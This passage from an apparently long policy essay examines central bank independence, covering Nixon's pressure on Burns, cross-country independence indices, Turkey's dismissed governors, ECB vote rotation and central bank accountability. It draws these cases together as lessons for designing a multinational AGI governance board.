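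The main rival explanation is that Burns was wrong about inflation. He told Congress in 1971 that the rules of economics were "not working in quite the way they used to", because prices kept rising despite high unemployment. Robert Hetzel, a Fed economist who studied Burns's papers, found that he blamed inflation on causes such as union power. *Arthur Burns and How Things Fell Apart in the 1970s* (Uneasy Money, 2019) describes how Karl Smith used Hetzel's work to defend Burns as a more coherent thinker than his critics allow. With unemployment near 6 per cent and controls holding prices down, many reputable economists thought the economy had room to grow. Burns's mistaken view of inflation would also explain his long campaign for an incomes policy, which a chair who simply obeyed Nixon would have dropped.

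But Burns's beliefs better explain why he didn't tighten monetary policy than why he eased it. In November 1970 he wrote that faster growth of the money supply could not be the answer, because people were hesitant to spend the money they had. In January 1972 he was still telling Nixon that the economy lacked confidence, not liquidity. Yet between those dates he pushed the FOMC to supply more money. Most likely, his beliefs and Nixon's pressure reinforced each other. If Burns thought that extra money would do little harm, he had little reason to fight Nixon, a friend, over it.

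In a 1979 lecture, *The Anguish of Central Banking*, Burns said that the Fed had the power to stop the inflation but was caught up in the political currents of the time, which put other goals ahead of stable prices. He was admitting weakness, but he did not say that he had obeyed Nixon.

Neither explanation of Burns's motives accounts for all of the inflation that followed. Food prices rose steeply in 1973, and the Arab oil embargo began that October. The government also removed the price controls in stages during 1973, which allowed some price increases that the controls had held back in 1971 and 1972. Abrams's yearly figures cannot separate these causes from the easy money.

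### Drechsel's estimate of what pressure costs

Drechsel tried to measure how political pressure on the Fed affects prices by going through the daily schedules of every president from Franklin Roosevelt to Barack Obama. The schedules record more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials between 1933 and 2016, 92 per cent of them with the chair. Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. Nixon and Burns were in contact 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971, compared with an average of three contacts a quarter over the whole period.

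A president may also call the chair just to ask for advice, so Drechsel needed a way to identify pressure. Drechsel used a structural vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each variable from the previous two years of all the variables. The variables are the number of contacts, a short-term interest rate, the price level, output, government spending and the deficit. Whatever the equations don't predict is a shock, and the researcher has to decide which shocks count as political pressure. Drechsel required a pressure shock to raise contacts, lower the interest rate, raise prices, and explain more of the jump in contacts in late 1971 than all other shocks combined.

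A shock that adds ten contacts in one quarter lowers the interest rate by about one percentage point and raises the price level by about 4 per cent after several years. It has no clear effect on output. An ordinary rate cut in the same model raises output by about 2 per cent after two years and affects prices only briefly. Drechsel argues that people notice the pressure and expect more inflation, much as the public does in Barro and Gordon's model. When Drechsel also required the shock to increase newspaper coverage of the pressure, the effect on prices doubled to 8 per cent.

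Nixon and Burns had 34 contacts in the second half of 1971. At an estimated 4 per cent rise in the price level for every ten contacts, half as many would raise prices by about 7 per cent, and all 34 by about 14 per cent. Prices doubled between 1971 and 1981, so even if the estimate is right, Nixon's pressure in those six months caused only a small part of the inflation of the 1970s.

The estimate is also uncertain. The method assumes that prices rise in the first two quarters, so the data can show only how large the rise is and how long it lasts. Even the 68 per cent range excludes zero only at some dates. The effect is weaker without the years before 1951, and without the assumption about late 1971 it is close to zero after three quarters. But when Drechsel looked for a general inflationary shock in late 1971, without using the contacts, prices rose only briefly, which makes it less likely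 that the end of gold convertibility explains the result.

Much therefore depends on what Nixon and Burns discussed in late 1971, and the journal complicates Drechsel's reading of it. Drechsel quotes Burns's remark about a decisive turning point in Nixon's state of mind as evidence about this period, but Burns wrote it in October 1972 to describe how calm and self-confident Nixon had become. The angriest passages Drechsel quotes, from July 1971, concern the quarrel over incomes policy, and many of the autumn meetings were about exchange rates and gold. Drechsel checked for this by leaving out meetings that other people attended. Prices then rose sooner, but the estimate became less precise. The November letter and the December telephone calls are much better evidence of pressure on monetary policy. But counting meetings cannot show whether Burns eased policy because of Nixon or because of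 his own beliefs, and the method depends on the assumption that Nixon was the cause.

### Truman and Johnson

Two earlier presidents put similar pressure on the Fed. During the Second World War the Fed had agreed to hold down the interest rate on government bonds, and Harry Truman wanted it to continue. In early 1951 he called the whole FOMC to the White House and insisted on it, as Financial History recounts. But in March the Treasury and the Fed reached an agreement, the Treasury-Fed Accord, that freed the Fed to set interest rates for its own purposes. Much of the Fed's modern independence therefore began as an understanding between officials rather than a statute. Kohn (2026), a former vice chair of the Fed, thinks that independence is now under greater threat than at any time since the Accord.

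Lyndon Johnson had more success bargaining with the Fed than threatening it. In late 1965 he summoned its chair, William McChesney Martin, to his Texas ranch and allegedly assaulted him while arguing over interest rates. Martin reportedly did not give in. In early 1967, however, the two reportedly agreed that the Fed would ease monetary policy and Johnson would get a tax increase through Congress. The Fed eased that spring, and in 1969 Martin told Congress that he regretted it. Drechsel added both episodes to the model and found a similar effect on prices.

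The Nixon case shows that a president can press a Fed chair for months without breaking any of the rules that protect the chair. We can't be sure the pressure worked, because the evidence of Burns's motives is mixed. We also can't tell whether stronger legal protection would have helped, since Martin had the same protection in 1965 and said no. It is also hard to know how unusual Nixon was, because he recorded himself, and a president who pressed the Fed just as hard through aides or unrecorded calls would leave much less evidence.

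## What cross-country statistics and natural experiments show about independence

The Nixon tapes and Burns's journal describe one president and one Fed chair. Economists have also compared dozens of countries to see whether inflation is lower where the law protects the central bank's independence. To do this, they first score each bank's independence based on the law that governs it.

### Scoring a central bank's law

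*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. It rated 16 legal features from 0 to 1, with 1 the most independent. On dismissal, for example, a bank gets 0 if the government can dismiss the governor unconditionally, 0.83 if it can do so only for reasons unrelated to policy, and 1 if the law makes no provision for dismissal.

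The total is a weighted average in which four rules about the governor count for 20 per cent, authority over policy for 15 per cent and the bank's legal objective for 15 per cent. Legal limits on the bank's lending to the government count for the other half, because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can pay its bills with new money. Suppose a law gives the governor a nine-year term (1), lets the legislature make the appointment (0.5), allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.83) and bans other government posts (1). These scores average 0.83, but at a 20 per cent weight they add only 0.17 to the bank's total.

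*Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2024) extends a newer index to cover 155 countries from 1923 to 2023. An earlier version scored 42 features, according to the Quality of Government Institute, which distributes the data. Romelli finds that countries at all income levels have continued to strengthen their central banks' legal independence. But *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2025) records many reforms in the past two decades that weakened it.

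### Counting governors

A government may ignore the law or work around it. Argentina's law gave the governor a four-year term, but by tradition governors offered to resign whenever the government, or even the finance minister, changed. Between 1950 and 1989, governors stayed in office for about a year on average.

Cukierman and colleagues therefore also measured turnover, the average number of changes of governor per year. If a country changes governors more often than about once every four or five years, the typical governor leaves before the next election and has little reason to pursue policies that take longer to work. The legal length of the term explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in turnover.

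This measure has a weakness too, because a governor who always obeys the government may keep the job for decades. Iceland had no change of governor in the 1980s and the highest inflation of any rich country in the sample. The table gives some of the scores, with the inflation rates converted from logarithms.

| | Legal score, 1980s | Changes of governor a year, 1980s | Average yearly inflation, 1980s |
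|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.1 | 3% |
| United States | 0.48 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Turkey | 0.46 | 0.4 | about 50% |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 1.0 | about 320% |
| Iceland | 0.34 | 0 | about 40% |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.3 | 3% |

### The correlation in rich countries

The best-known comparison is *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* by Alesina and Summers (1993). They combined two earlier indices of central bank independence for 16 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and found "a near perfect negative correlation" between independence and inflation from 1955 to 1988. They also found little evidence that independence affected unemployment or the level or stability of economic growth. Low inflation therefore seemed to involve no trade-off, although in Rogoff's model a conservative central banker makes output less stable.

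Cukierman and colleagues found a similar pattern among 21 rich countries. They estimated that inflation was about three percentage points lower in a country with a legal independence score like West Germany's (0.69) than in one with a score like Norway's (0.17). But when they divided the index into its parts, the limits on lending to the government accounted for the result. The rules on governors, policy authority and objectives added nothing significant. *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, a 2007 review from the Congressional Research Service, notes that researchers tended to neglect this finding.

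This finding weakens the case for protecting an AGI board mainly through long terms and for-cause removal. The closest equivalent of a limit on central bank lending to the government would be a legal ban on particular uses of the system, such as spying on the government's opponents. Such a ban would bind the board even if its members were inclined to do what the government wanted.

Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, tested whether the correlation between independence and low inflation holds after controlling for other differences between countries. They used the legal scores from Cukierman and colleagues and inflation from 1973 to 1994. Across 18 rich countries, a difference in scores as large as that between Norway and West Germany was associated with inflation 3.8 points lower. When they controlled for eight other factors, including imports, government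 debt, political instability and inflation before 1973, the estimate fell to 1.8 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Countries that imported more had lower inflation, and those with more debt or a history of inflation had higher inflation.

Campillo and Miron's result weakens the case for independence without refuting it. With nine factors and only 18 countries, the estimates are imprecise. Central bank laws also rarely change, so a law that held inflation down in the 1980s may have done the same in the 1960s. By holding earlier inflation constant, Campillo and Miron may have removed part of the effect they were trying to measure.

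Later evidence is just as divided. According to the Mercatus Center paper, Klomp and de Haan combined 59 studies in 2010 and found that independence is associated with lower inflation in OECD countries. Marginal Revolution's *What matters for central banks?* (2025) quotes a study of 37 advanced economies in which the general quality of a country's institutions mattered but central bank independence had no significant effect. However, many rich countries had already made their central banks independent by the period that study covers, which left less variation in independence to study.

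### Poorer countries, and which came first

In the 51 poorer countries that Cukierman and colleagues studied, scores for legal independence had no clear relationship with inflation. The typical score was almost the same as in rich countries, and Argentina, Peru and Nicaragua all scored above the median despite having some of the worst inflation in the world. Inflation was much more closely related to the turnover of central bank governors. One extra change of governor every five years was associated with an estimated inflation rate of about 17 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

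Part of that relationship exists because inflation also causes governors to lose their jobs. Cukierman and colleagues compared each decade with the one before and found that high turnover predicted higher inflation in the next decade, and high inflation predicted higher turnover, so a country can get stuck in a cycle of the two.

Inflation can also lead countries to change the law. Romelli found in *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* that reforms tend to follow high inflation. This can make strict laws look ineffective in comparisons between countries, because some countries adopted them only recently, in response to high inflation. Comparing the same country before and after a reform can instead overstate the law's effect, since unusually high inflation tends to fall anyway.

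Using more recent data, *More Effective Than We Thought* (Garriga and Rodriguez, 2019) studied 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013 and found lower inflation where central banks had greater legal independence. But *Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2016) had shown that such results depend heavily on which countries a researcher includes. Both this finding and the earlier one, that legal independence made no difference in poorer countries, are therefore uncertain.

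### Can anyone measure independence?

Thomas Cargill, who wrote the Mercatus Center paper, thinks the whole approach is mistaken. Legal scores stay constant for decades while the real relationship between a bank and its government changes, and nobody has a consistent long-run measure of that relationship. Cargill corrected Japan's score in the data Alesina and Summers used and reran the comparison. The corrected scores still explained about half of the variation in inflation across the 16 countries. But they implied that inflation between 1961 and 1997 averaged 7.2 per cent in Japan and 4.0 per cent in the United States, when it actually averaged 4.7 per cent in both.

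Two badly predicted countries don't disprove a general tendency. Random scoring errors normally weaken a correlation, so they can't easily explain why one appears. Errors in the same direction are a more serious problem. Cargill found no documents to support the high legal score that several studies gave the Bank of Japan, and a researcher who already knows that a country has low inflation may overrate the independence its central bank law provides.

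### Replacements and pressure

Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, offer a better measure of what governments actually do. They examined 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024 and read news reports to find the reason for each. They judged 50 of the changes to be politically motivated. The share was 48 per cent in emerging markets and 13 per cent in advanced economies. Governors who left in politically motivated changes had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the rest.

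A country's score for the legal independence of its central bank had almost no relationship with how often its government replaced the governor for political reasons. These replacements predicted how far forecasters' long-term inflation expectations exceeded the central bank's target, but legal scores did not. The gap was about one percentage point where most changes of governor were political, and more than two points where such changes were the norm.

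To better estimate the effect of political replacements, Bolhuis and colleagues compared countries after one with countries that had no change of governor at the time, adjusting for earlier inflation, growth and interest rates. Short-term interest rates fell after a political replacement, and inflation rose. Economic growth also rose for a while, which helps explain why politicians replace governors. The comparison establishes cause only if the two groups' economies would have followed parallel trends without the replacements, and the estimates have wide margins of error.

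Long-term expectations rose by about one point over two years when the new governor held unorthodox views, such as a willingness to help finance the government, but didn't change when the new governor was orthodox. That could mean that a competent successor limits the damage. But the researchers classified governors partly from news about their whole time in office, so a governor whose policies went badly may have been more likely to be labeled unorthodox.

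A government can also apply pressure without replacing anyone. In *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, Binder (2021) went through country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018 and recorded each mention of political pressure. About 10 per cent of the banks faced it in an average year, including many with strong legal independence. In a summary on Econbrowser under the same title, Binder adds that 39 per cent faced it at least once and that over 90 per cent of cases involved demands for easier monetary policy.

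Binder found higher inflation where central banks came under political pressure, which fits with Drechsel's estimates for the United States. We can't tell from the reports whether the pressure caused the inflation or the reverse. The reports also miss pressure that stays private, as much of Nixon's did at the time, so pressure is probably more common than they suggest.

In many countries, how governments behave predicts inflation better than the text of the law does, which is the most important result for anyone designing a new board. An AGI board could have a model statute on its first day, but it would have no tradition of politicians leaving it alone. Its founders could at least make interference easier to see, for example by requiring the government to publish its reasons whenever a board member leaves early. Even so, these patterns in central banking emerged only from decades of data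 across dozens of countries, and an AGI board might make its most important decisions within a few years.

### The Bank of England in 1997

Studying a sudden change in one country avoids some of the problems of comparing many countries. On 6 May 1997, five days after the Labour Party won the British general election, the new finance minister, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. The decision surprised investors, so their reaction shows how much they valued independence.

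Britain issues ordinary government bonds and bonds whose payments rise with prices. The difference between their yields is a rough measure of the inflation investors expect, although it also includes compensation for inflation risk. In the weeks after the announcement, this difference fell by roughly half a percentage point for long-term bonds. Brown also raised interest rates by a quarter of a point on the day of the announcement, which may have contributed, but a single small rise would not normally change expectations ten years ahead by much.

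Parliament did not pass the necessary law until 1998, so investors were responding to a promise, though one from a government with a majority large enough to keep it. The Treasury still set the inflation target, so instrument independence alone was enough to lower expectations.

Bond-market evidence doesn't show how much independence lowered inflation itself. British inflation averaged 4.5 per cent from 1985 to 1995 and 2.5 per cent from 1995 to 2000, according to the Mercatus Center paper. But inflation also fell from 3.5 to 2.5 per cent in the United States and from 3.3 to 1.7 per cent in Canada, and neither country made a comparable change to its law.

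### Turkey's dismissed governors

Turkey is the clearest recent example of a central bank losing its independence. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed one central bank governor in July 2019 and another in November 2020. He dismissed the next governor, Naci Ağbal, in March 2021, two days after the bank raised its interest rate from 17 to 19 per cent, and the lira fell sharply when markets opened.

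Ağbal's successor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, cut the rate to 14 per cent between September and December 2021, even though inflation was rising. Yearly inflation went from about 16 per cent in March 2021 to 36 per cent that December and peaked at about 85 per cent in October 2022. The worldwide rise in energy prices in 2022 would have pushed up Turkish inflation under any governor, but few other energy importers had inflation anywhere near as high.

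We can't estimate how much harm a typical dismissal does from one country with an unusual president, but we can follow each step from the dismissal to the rate cuts, the weaker currency and the higher prices. The recovery also depended on the president. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan changed his mind about policy and appointed a new economic team, and the central bank raised its rate from 8.5 to 50 per cent by March 2024. No new law prevented him from returning to the old policy.

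### How markets react to attacks on the Fed

Trump's attacks on the Fed have given researchers many small natural experiments. Bianchi, Gómez-Cram and colleagues (2023), in *Threats to Central Bank Independence*, compared market prices just before and after tweets in which he criticised the Fed during his first term. On average, the tweets lowered the interest rates that investors expected the Fed to set, especially for dates further ahead. Since little else happens in so short a time, the tweets almost certainly caused the change. This shows that investors thought the pressure might work, which is weaker evidence of political influence than an actual change in Fed policy would be.

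Threats of dismissal can have a different effect. On 16 July 2025, after reports that Trump would soon dismiss Powell, two-year bond yields fell while thirty-year yields rose, and the dollar and share prices dropped. Trump denied the reports within about an hour, and most of the moves reversed. Investors seem to have expected a new chair to cut interest rates soon and allow more inflation later, although thirty-year yields also rise when investors want more compensation for general uncertainty.

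A small market reaction is harder to interpret. When Trump tried to dismiss the governor Lisa Cook in August 2025, markets reacted fairly little. Investors may have thought that one governor mattered little, or expected the courts to protect her, as the Supreme Court did in 2026. Market prices may also fail to reflect slower damage. According to Bolhuis and colleagues' summary, Svec and Tortorice (2025) argue that households may suspect political control whenever a central bank does what the government has demanded, even if the bank is legally independent. A president who demands a rate cut can therefore damage trust in it, even if the Fed would have made the cut anyway.

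The public can see signs in the bond market that a central bank is losing its independence, but an AGI board would have no equivalent. The nearest thing might be AI companies' share prices, which could well rise if investors thought politicians had forced a cautious board to release a system.

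## How votes rotate among member states in the ECB Governing Council

Erdoğan could dismiss three central bank governors in under two years because Turkey's central bank was under only one government. The ECB serves 21 countries, and no single country can replace its leadership. But a shared central bank has to give every country a say without making its council too large to make decisions.

When the euro started in 1999, the Governing Council's 17 members were eleven national governors and the six members of the Executive Board. Willem Buiter, a former member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, thought at the time that 17 was already too many for serious discussion and that thirty "would be a mob". Howarth (2009) quotes Buiter in *Euro Area Enlargement and European Central Bank Reform* and also describes a worry about voting power. In a euro area of 27 countries, the 17 smallest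 would produce about a tenth of the output, yet their governors would have a majority on the Council. Many of the expected new members were also poorer countries with faster growth and higher inflation, so their governors might want higher interest rates than suited France or Germany.

### The rotation rule

In March 2003 the EU's leaders unanimously approved a new voting rule that the ECB had drafted. Finland and the Netherlands had held out until then, according to Agence Europe's *Adoption of draft reform of voting procedure within ECB Board of Governors* (2003). Every member state then had to ratify the change, which is now in Article 10.2 of the ECB's Statute.

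The rule caps the number of votes at 21. The six Executive Board members always vote, and the national governors share the other 15 votes. How often a governor votes depends on the country's rank, which comes from this formula:

score = 5/6 × share of the euro area's GDP + 1/6 × share of the euro area's bank assets

A country with 3 per cent of the GDP and 9 per cent of the bank assets scores 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 per cent, the same as a country with 4 per cent of each. The ECB updates the ranking every five years and whenever a country joins.

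The governors of the top five countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands) share four votes, so each votes 80 per cent of the time. Since Bulgaria joined in January 2026, the other 16 governors have shared eleven votes, so each votes about 69 per cent of the time. In any given month, six governors therefore have no vote, one from the top five and five from the rest. When a 22nd country joins, the ECB will have to split the 16 and the newcomer into a middle group and a group of the smallest countries.

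| Euro countries | Five largest | Middle group | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 (in 2015) | 5 share 4 votes (80%) | 14 share 11 (79%) | no separate group |
| 21 (since January 2026) | 5 share 4 votes (80%) | 16 share 11 (69%) | no separate group |
| 22 | 5 share 4 votes (80%) | 11 share 8 (73%) | 6 share 3 (50%) |
| 27 (every current EU member) | 5 share 4 votes (80%) | 14 share 8 (57%) | 8 share 3 (38%) |

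After the next enlargement of the euro area, middle-sized countries will vote 73 per cent of the time, up from 69 per cent, while the smallest countries' share will fall to 50 per cent.

Rotation started only when Lithuania became the 19th member in January 2015, although the Statute allowed it from the 16th member. The Council postponed the start because the Statute forbids an arrangement in which the largest countries vote less often than the others. With 16 governors, the eleven from smaller countries would have shared eleven votes and voted every month, while the German governor would have missed one month in five. Even with 18, the smaller countries would have voted 85 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Germany.

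Votes rotate monthly, starting from a random point in the list of countries (Baez Seara and Deyanova, 2026, *A new member at the table*). Since 2015 the Council has set interest rates only about every six weeks, so a governor's turn without a vote sometimes falls in a month with no rate decision. Governors without a vote still attend, receive all the documents and speak.

Rotation doesn't apply to decisions about the ECB's own finances, such as its capital, its foreign reserves and the sharing of profits and losses. The Executive Board has no vote on these. Each national central bank's vote counts in proportion to its share of the ECB's capital, and a qualified majority requires two thirds of the capital and at least half of the shareholders. The countries that provide the capital therefore control how the ECB uses it, but they get no extra votes on interest rates.

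### Experts or delegates?

The ECB's case for the rule depends on the idea that governors take part in a personal capacity. The governor of the Bank of France, for example, is supposed to sit on the Council as an expert on the whole euro area, not to speak for France. Article 7 of the Statute protects this role by forbidding members to take instructions. In its *Recommendation, under Article 10.6 of the Statute* (2003), the ECB listed personal participation among the rule's five principles, along with one member one vote, representativeness, transparency and automatic adjustment to new members.

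The Council had considered several alternatives. One was to group countries into constituencies, as the International Monetary Fund does, but members objected that this would make governors regional representatives. They also rejected votes weighted by economic size, and a plan for governors to elect a few from among themselves, which might have created a market for votes.

Howarth argues that the ranking contradicts the principle it was meant to preserve. If governors are independent experts, the size of their countries shouldn't matter. The ECB answered that rank determines only how often a governor votes, and that every vote cast counts equally. But over a year, a governor who votes more often has more weight. A German governor who votes 80 per cent of the time has on average 3.8 per cent of the Council's voting power, and a Maltese governor 3.3 per cent. With 27 countries, the figure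 for Malta would fall to 1.8 per cent.

The choice of formula also looks like a bargain between countries. According to Howarth, the Dutch governor opposed counting population, which would have let Poland take the Netherlands' place among the top five, and Luxembourg's governor wanted the formula to include banks, which are a large part of that country's economy. The European Commission, by contrast, suggested weighting population and GDP equally, according to a European Parliament summary. Howarth admits that much of this account is speculative, because the Council negotiated in private. It rests on interviews with a few ECB officials and on how well the result fits each country's interests.

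### Do governors favour their own countries?

The ECB does not publish how individual members voted. In September 2012, when a journalist asked its president, Mario Draghi, about a decision that had not been unanimous, he confirmed one dissent and added, "It is up to you to guess." Economists have so far had to infer how governors behave from the interest rates the Council set and its members' speeches.

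Hayo and Méon (2013), in *Behind closed doors*, used the Taylor rule, a formula that describes how central banks usually set interest rates:

i = r* + π* + β(π − π*) + γy

- i is the interest rate the central bank wants.
- r* is the long-run interest rate after inflation.
- π is expected inflation, and π* is the target.
- y is how far output is above its trend.
- β and γ measure how strongly the bank responds to inflation and output.

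The paper calculates the interest rate that each country would have chosen between 1999 and 2006, and the rate that would have suited the euro area as a whole. It then combines these rates in 14 ways, assuming for example that members voted, bargained or followed the president, and compares the results with the actual overnight rate. The best match came from assuming that all members pursued national interests and bargained with weights equal to their countries' shares of GDP. This scenario missed the actual rate by 0.86 percentage points on average and explained 78 per cent of its variation. The scenario in which all members cared only about the euro area missed by 1.04 points and explained 25 per cent.

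This is weaker evidence of national bias than it seems. If bargaining produced the GDP-weighted average of the rates members want, and all countries responded to inflation and output in the same way, the result would be almost exactly the rate that suits the euro area as a whole, and nobody could tell selfish governors from public-spirited ones. The difference between the two scenarios must therefore come largely from differences between the estimated formulas, and Hayo and Méon took most of the national formulas from studies of the years before the euro. Even their best scenario predicted an average rate of 3.77 per cent, when the actual average was 2.98 per cent.

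*National Representation in Supranational Institutions* (Badinger and Nitsch, 2013), however, found no such influence. It estimated a single Taylor rule for the ECB from 1999 to mid-2008 but varied the weight given to each country's economy. Weighting countries by GDP explained 23 per cent of the monthly changes in the ECB's main rate. Weighting them by their nationals' presence on the Governing Council explained about 20 per cent, so the Council's make-up did not help to predict its decisions. The best fit came from weighting countries by the nationalities of middle managers in the ECB's core departments. Badinger and Nitsch treat this as only indicative, because a better fit isn't a formal test, and trying many sets of weights can produce a good fit by chance. If they are right, though, a rule about votes doesn't cover some of the people who shape the decisions.

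Speeches provide more direct evidence of what individual members think. *The (Home) Bias of European Central Bankers* (Bennani and Neuenkirch, 2015) measured the tone of 1,618 speeches by Council members and found that different growth forecasts across the euro area helped explain why some speakers favoured tighter policy than others. *ECB Council Members' Objectives and Public Debt at Home* (Heinemann and Kemper, 2026) used language models to score 4,680 speeches from 1997 to 2024. When a country's public debt rose relative to its GDP, its governor tended to put less emphasis on price stability and more on other aims, particularly the distribution of income and wealth. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between countries and for anything that affected all of them in the same year. Governments appointing different people explained only part of the shift.

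Speeches are an imperfect guide to votes, because a governor may say things to please an audience at home and still vote for what the euro area needs. In the United States, votes are public, so researchers can check them directly. Hayo and Méon cite studies in which regional unemployment helps predict how Reserve Bank presidents vote on the FOMC. One of these studies, by Meade and Sheets, found a similar regional influence on the Federal Reserve Board's governors, who are supposed to consider only the country as a whole.

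Together, the studies make it likely that where members come from shapes their views, even when nobody instructs them. It is much less clear whether this has changed the ECB's interest rate. The Council usually decides by consensus, which gives governors without a vote some influence and makes it harder for any one country to get its way. But members know which side would win a vote, so voting rights can still affect a decision when no vote is held.

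### Complaints from Germany and Ireland

In 2014, as the start of rotation approached, German politicians objected that their country, which had the largest economy, would sometimes have no vote. In the FDP's *Rotation im EZB-Rat ist inakzeptabel* (2014), Christian Lindner, the liberal party's leader, demanded a permanent German vote because Germany had provided 27 per cent of the ECB's capital. The Eurosceptic AfD wanted a veto for the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. According to Business Recorder, Markus Söder, a Bavarian conservative, warned that the Council could schedule controversial decisions for the months when Germany had no vote. The finance ministry rejected these demands, saying that European rather than national interests govern the ECB.

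Something like what Söder feared happened in March 2016, when the Bundesbank's president, Jens Weidmann, had no vote as the Council expanded its bond purchases, which he opposed. A column in City A.M. presented this as proof that he had been marginalised, but the rota had been public well in advance, as the Bundesbank's *How voting rights rotate on the ECB Governing Council* shows, and its starting point was random. Weidmann was also in a small minority, so his vote would not have changed the result.

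Rotation has barely changed Germany's share of the votes. Its governor has an average of 3.8 per cent under rotation and would have 3.7 per cent if all 27 Council members voted. The Executive Board gained most, with 29 per cent of the votes instead of 22.

This system disadvantaged the smaller countries. Levasseur reports in *Rotation of voting on the ECB Governing Council* that Irish critics said the ranking had ended the myth of equality between members and made Ireland a second-tier country. Levasseur replied that Irish governors could still speak and that the Council aimed for consensus, but accepted that enlargement would dilute Ireland's vote. Enlargement has since reduced Ireland's voting frequency from 79 per cent in 2015 to 69 per cent now, while Germany's is fixed at 80 per cent however many countries join.

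### The Fed's rotation

The Fed rotates votes yearly, and much less evenly than the ECB. The president of the New York Fed always votes, those of Chicago and Cleveland vote every other year, and the other nine vote one year in three, according to the ECB's *Rotation of voting rights in the Governing Council* (2014). The groups are fixed in law. The president of the San Francisco Fed votes only one year in three, even though its district includes California, the state with the largest economy. The ECB's automatic ranking would have moved San Francisco to a group that votes more often long ago.

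Americans have had less reason to object, because regional votes matter less at the Fed. The Reserve Banks have five of the FOMC's twelve votes, while national governors have 15 of the 21 at the ECB. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, points out that the Board in Washington must also approve each Reserve Bank president, whereas the ECB's national governors are appointed purely at the national level. It concludes that local interests are more likely to bias decisions at the ECB.

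### What a multinational AGI board could copy

Countries sharing an AGI project could model its board on the ECB's Governing Council. Each country would choose one board member for a fixed term but could not give that member orders. Jointly appointed members would always vote, and the others would take turns. Howarth argues that having national governors on the council helped persuade sceptical publics to accept the euro, and governments asked to give up control of an AGI project would probably need similar reassurance.

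Countries in an AGI project would also have to agree on how to rank themselves. Those that supplied money and computer chips would want their contributions to count, while populous countries could argue that an accident would endanger their people just as much. *How Should Large and Small Countries Be Represented in a Currency Union?* (2004), a theoretical paper, finds that voting power should rarely match economic size exactly. The best weights have to protect common policy from shifts in national preferences without making it respond too much or too little to one country's economic troubles. An AGI project could borrow the ECB's compromise, in which contributions count only in votes on the bank's own finances. But EU governments said in 2003 that the rotation rule should set no precedent for other EU institutions.

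A ban on instructions from governments would not make board members neutral. A member from a country with a leading AI company might sincerely believe a system is safer than their colleagues do, much as governors from indebted countries seem to worry less about inflation. Secret votes would protect members from retaliation at home but also make this bias harder to detect.

Rotation suits interest rate decisions because the Council can correct a mistake six weeks later, when a different set of governors has the vote. If an AGI board had to decide whether to release a system that nobody could recall, the outcome might depend on which countries happened to have a vote that month. The board could avoid this by letting every member vote on irreversible decisions. The ECB has a similar rule for the practical details of its rotation, which need the support of two thirds of all members, whether or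 not they currently have a vote. However, including every member would make the board slower when it made its most important decisions.

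## How central banks answer to the public, and whether that makes them legitimate

Full accountability means explaining decisions to someone who can judge them and impose consequences. Central banks explain their decisions extensively but face few consequences for them. Europeans cannot find out which members of the ECB's Governing Council supported an interest rate decision. Americans can see how FOMC members voted, but they cannot vote those officials out.

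### What legislators can demand

Since 1978 the Fed has had to send Congress regular written reports (Labonte 2014, *Federal Reserve*), and its chair testifies about monetary policy twice a year. The ECB's president appears before a committee of the European Parliament four times a year. Members of the Parliament can ask whatever they like, but they cannot give the ECB instructions or dismiss anyone.

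The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2016) distinguishes disclosure, the release of information, from oversight, in which an outsider evaluates the institution. The Fed discloses a lot, but the law limits oversight. *Title 31* of the U.S. Code bars the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, from auditing the Fed's monetary policy decisions, transactions directed by the Federal Open Market Committee, or dealings with foreign central banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let the GAO examine the Fed's lending programmes and some of its market transactions. It also required the Fed to report any new emergency lending within seven days and publish updates every 30 days. Some members of Congress want to go further, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 115-318* describes one bill to widen the audits. Janet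 Yellen, the Fed's chair from 2014 to 2018, objected to an earlier bill, arguing that such audits would politicise monetary policy.

| Device | What it brings out | What it can cost an official |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony | Public answers from the chair or president | Embarrassment, and perhaps a Fed chair's second term |
| Fed minutes and ECB accounts | A summary of the arguments after three or four weeks, mostly without names | Very little |
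| Fed transcripts | Almost every word, after five years | Reputation |
| Published votes (Fed only) | Who dissented | Influence over colleagues |
| GAO audits | Problems in bank supervision, operations and emergency lending | A critical report |
| The Fed's inspector general, whom its chair appoints | Waste and misconduct | An investigation, and possibly the job |
| A change in the law | Whatever the legislature wants to know | Powers or even the office itself |

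Only the last device seriously threatens a whole board, and the European Parliament doesn't have it, because changing the ECB's independence requires a new treaty. Kohn says elected politicians control the Fed over the medium and long term through appointments. Members of the ECB's Executive Board can't serve a second term, which removes the temptation Burns may have felt in 1977 but also means nobody can punish poor work by refusing to reappoint them.

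Recent American experience suggests that personal misconduct is riskier for a central banker than bad policy. In 2021 the presidents of the Dallas and Boston Reserve Banks retired early after their financial disclosures revealed active trading. The Fed was also slow to respond to rising inflation that year, partly because of its policy framework, according to Kohn. Yet in May 2022, with inflation above 8 per cent, the Senate confirmed Powell for a second term as chair by 80 votes to 19.

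### Votes that hide disagreement

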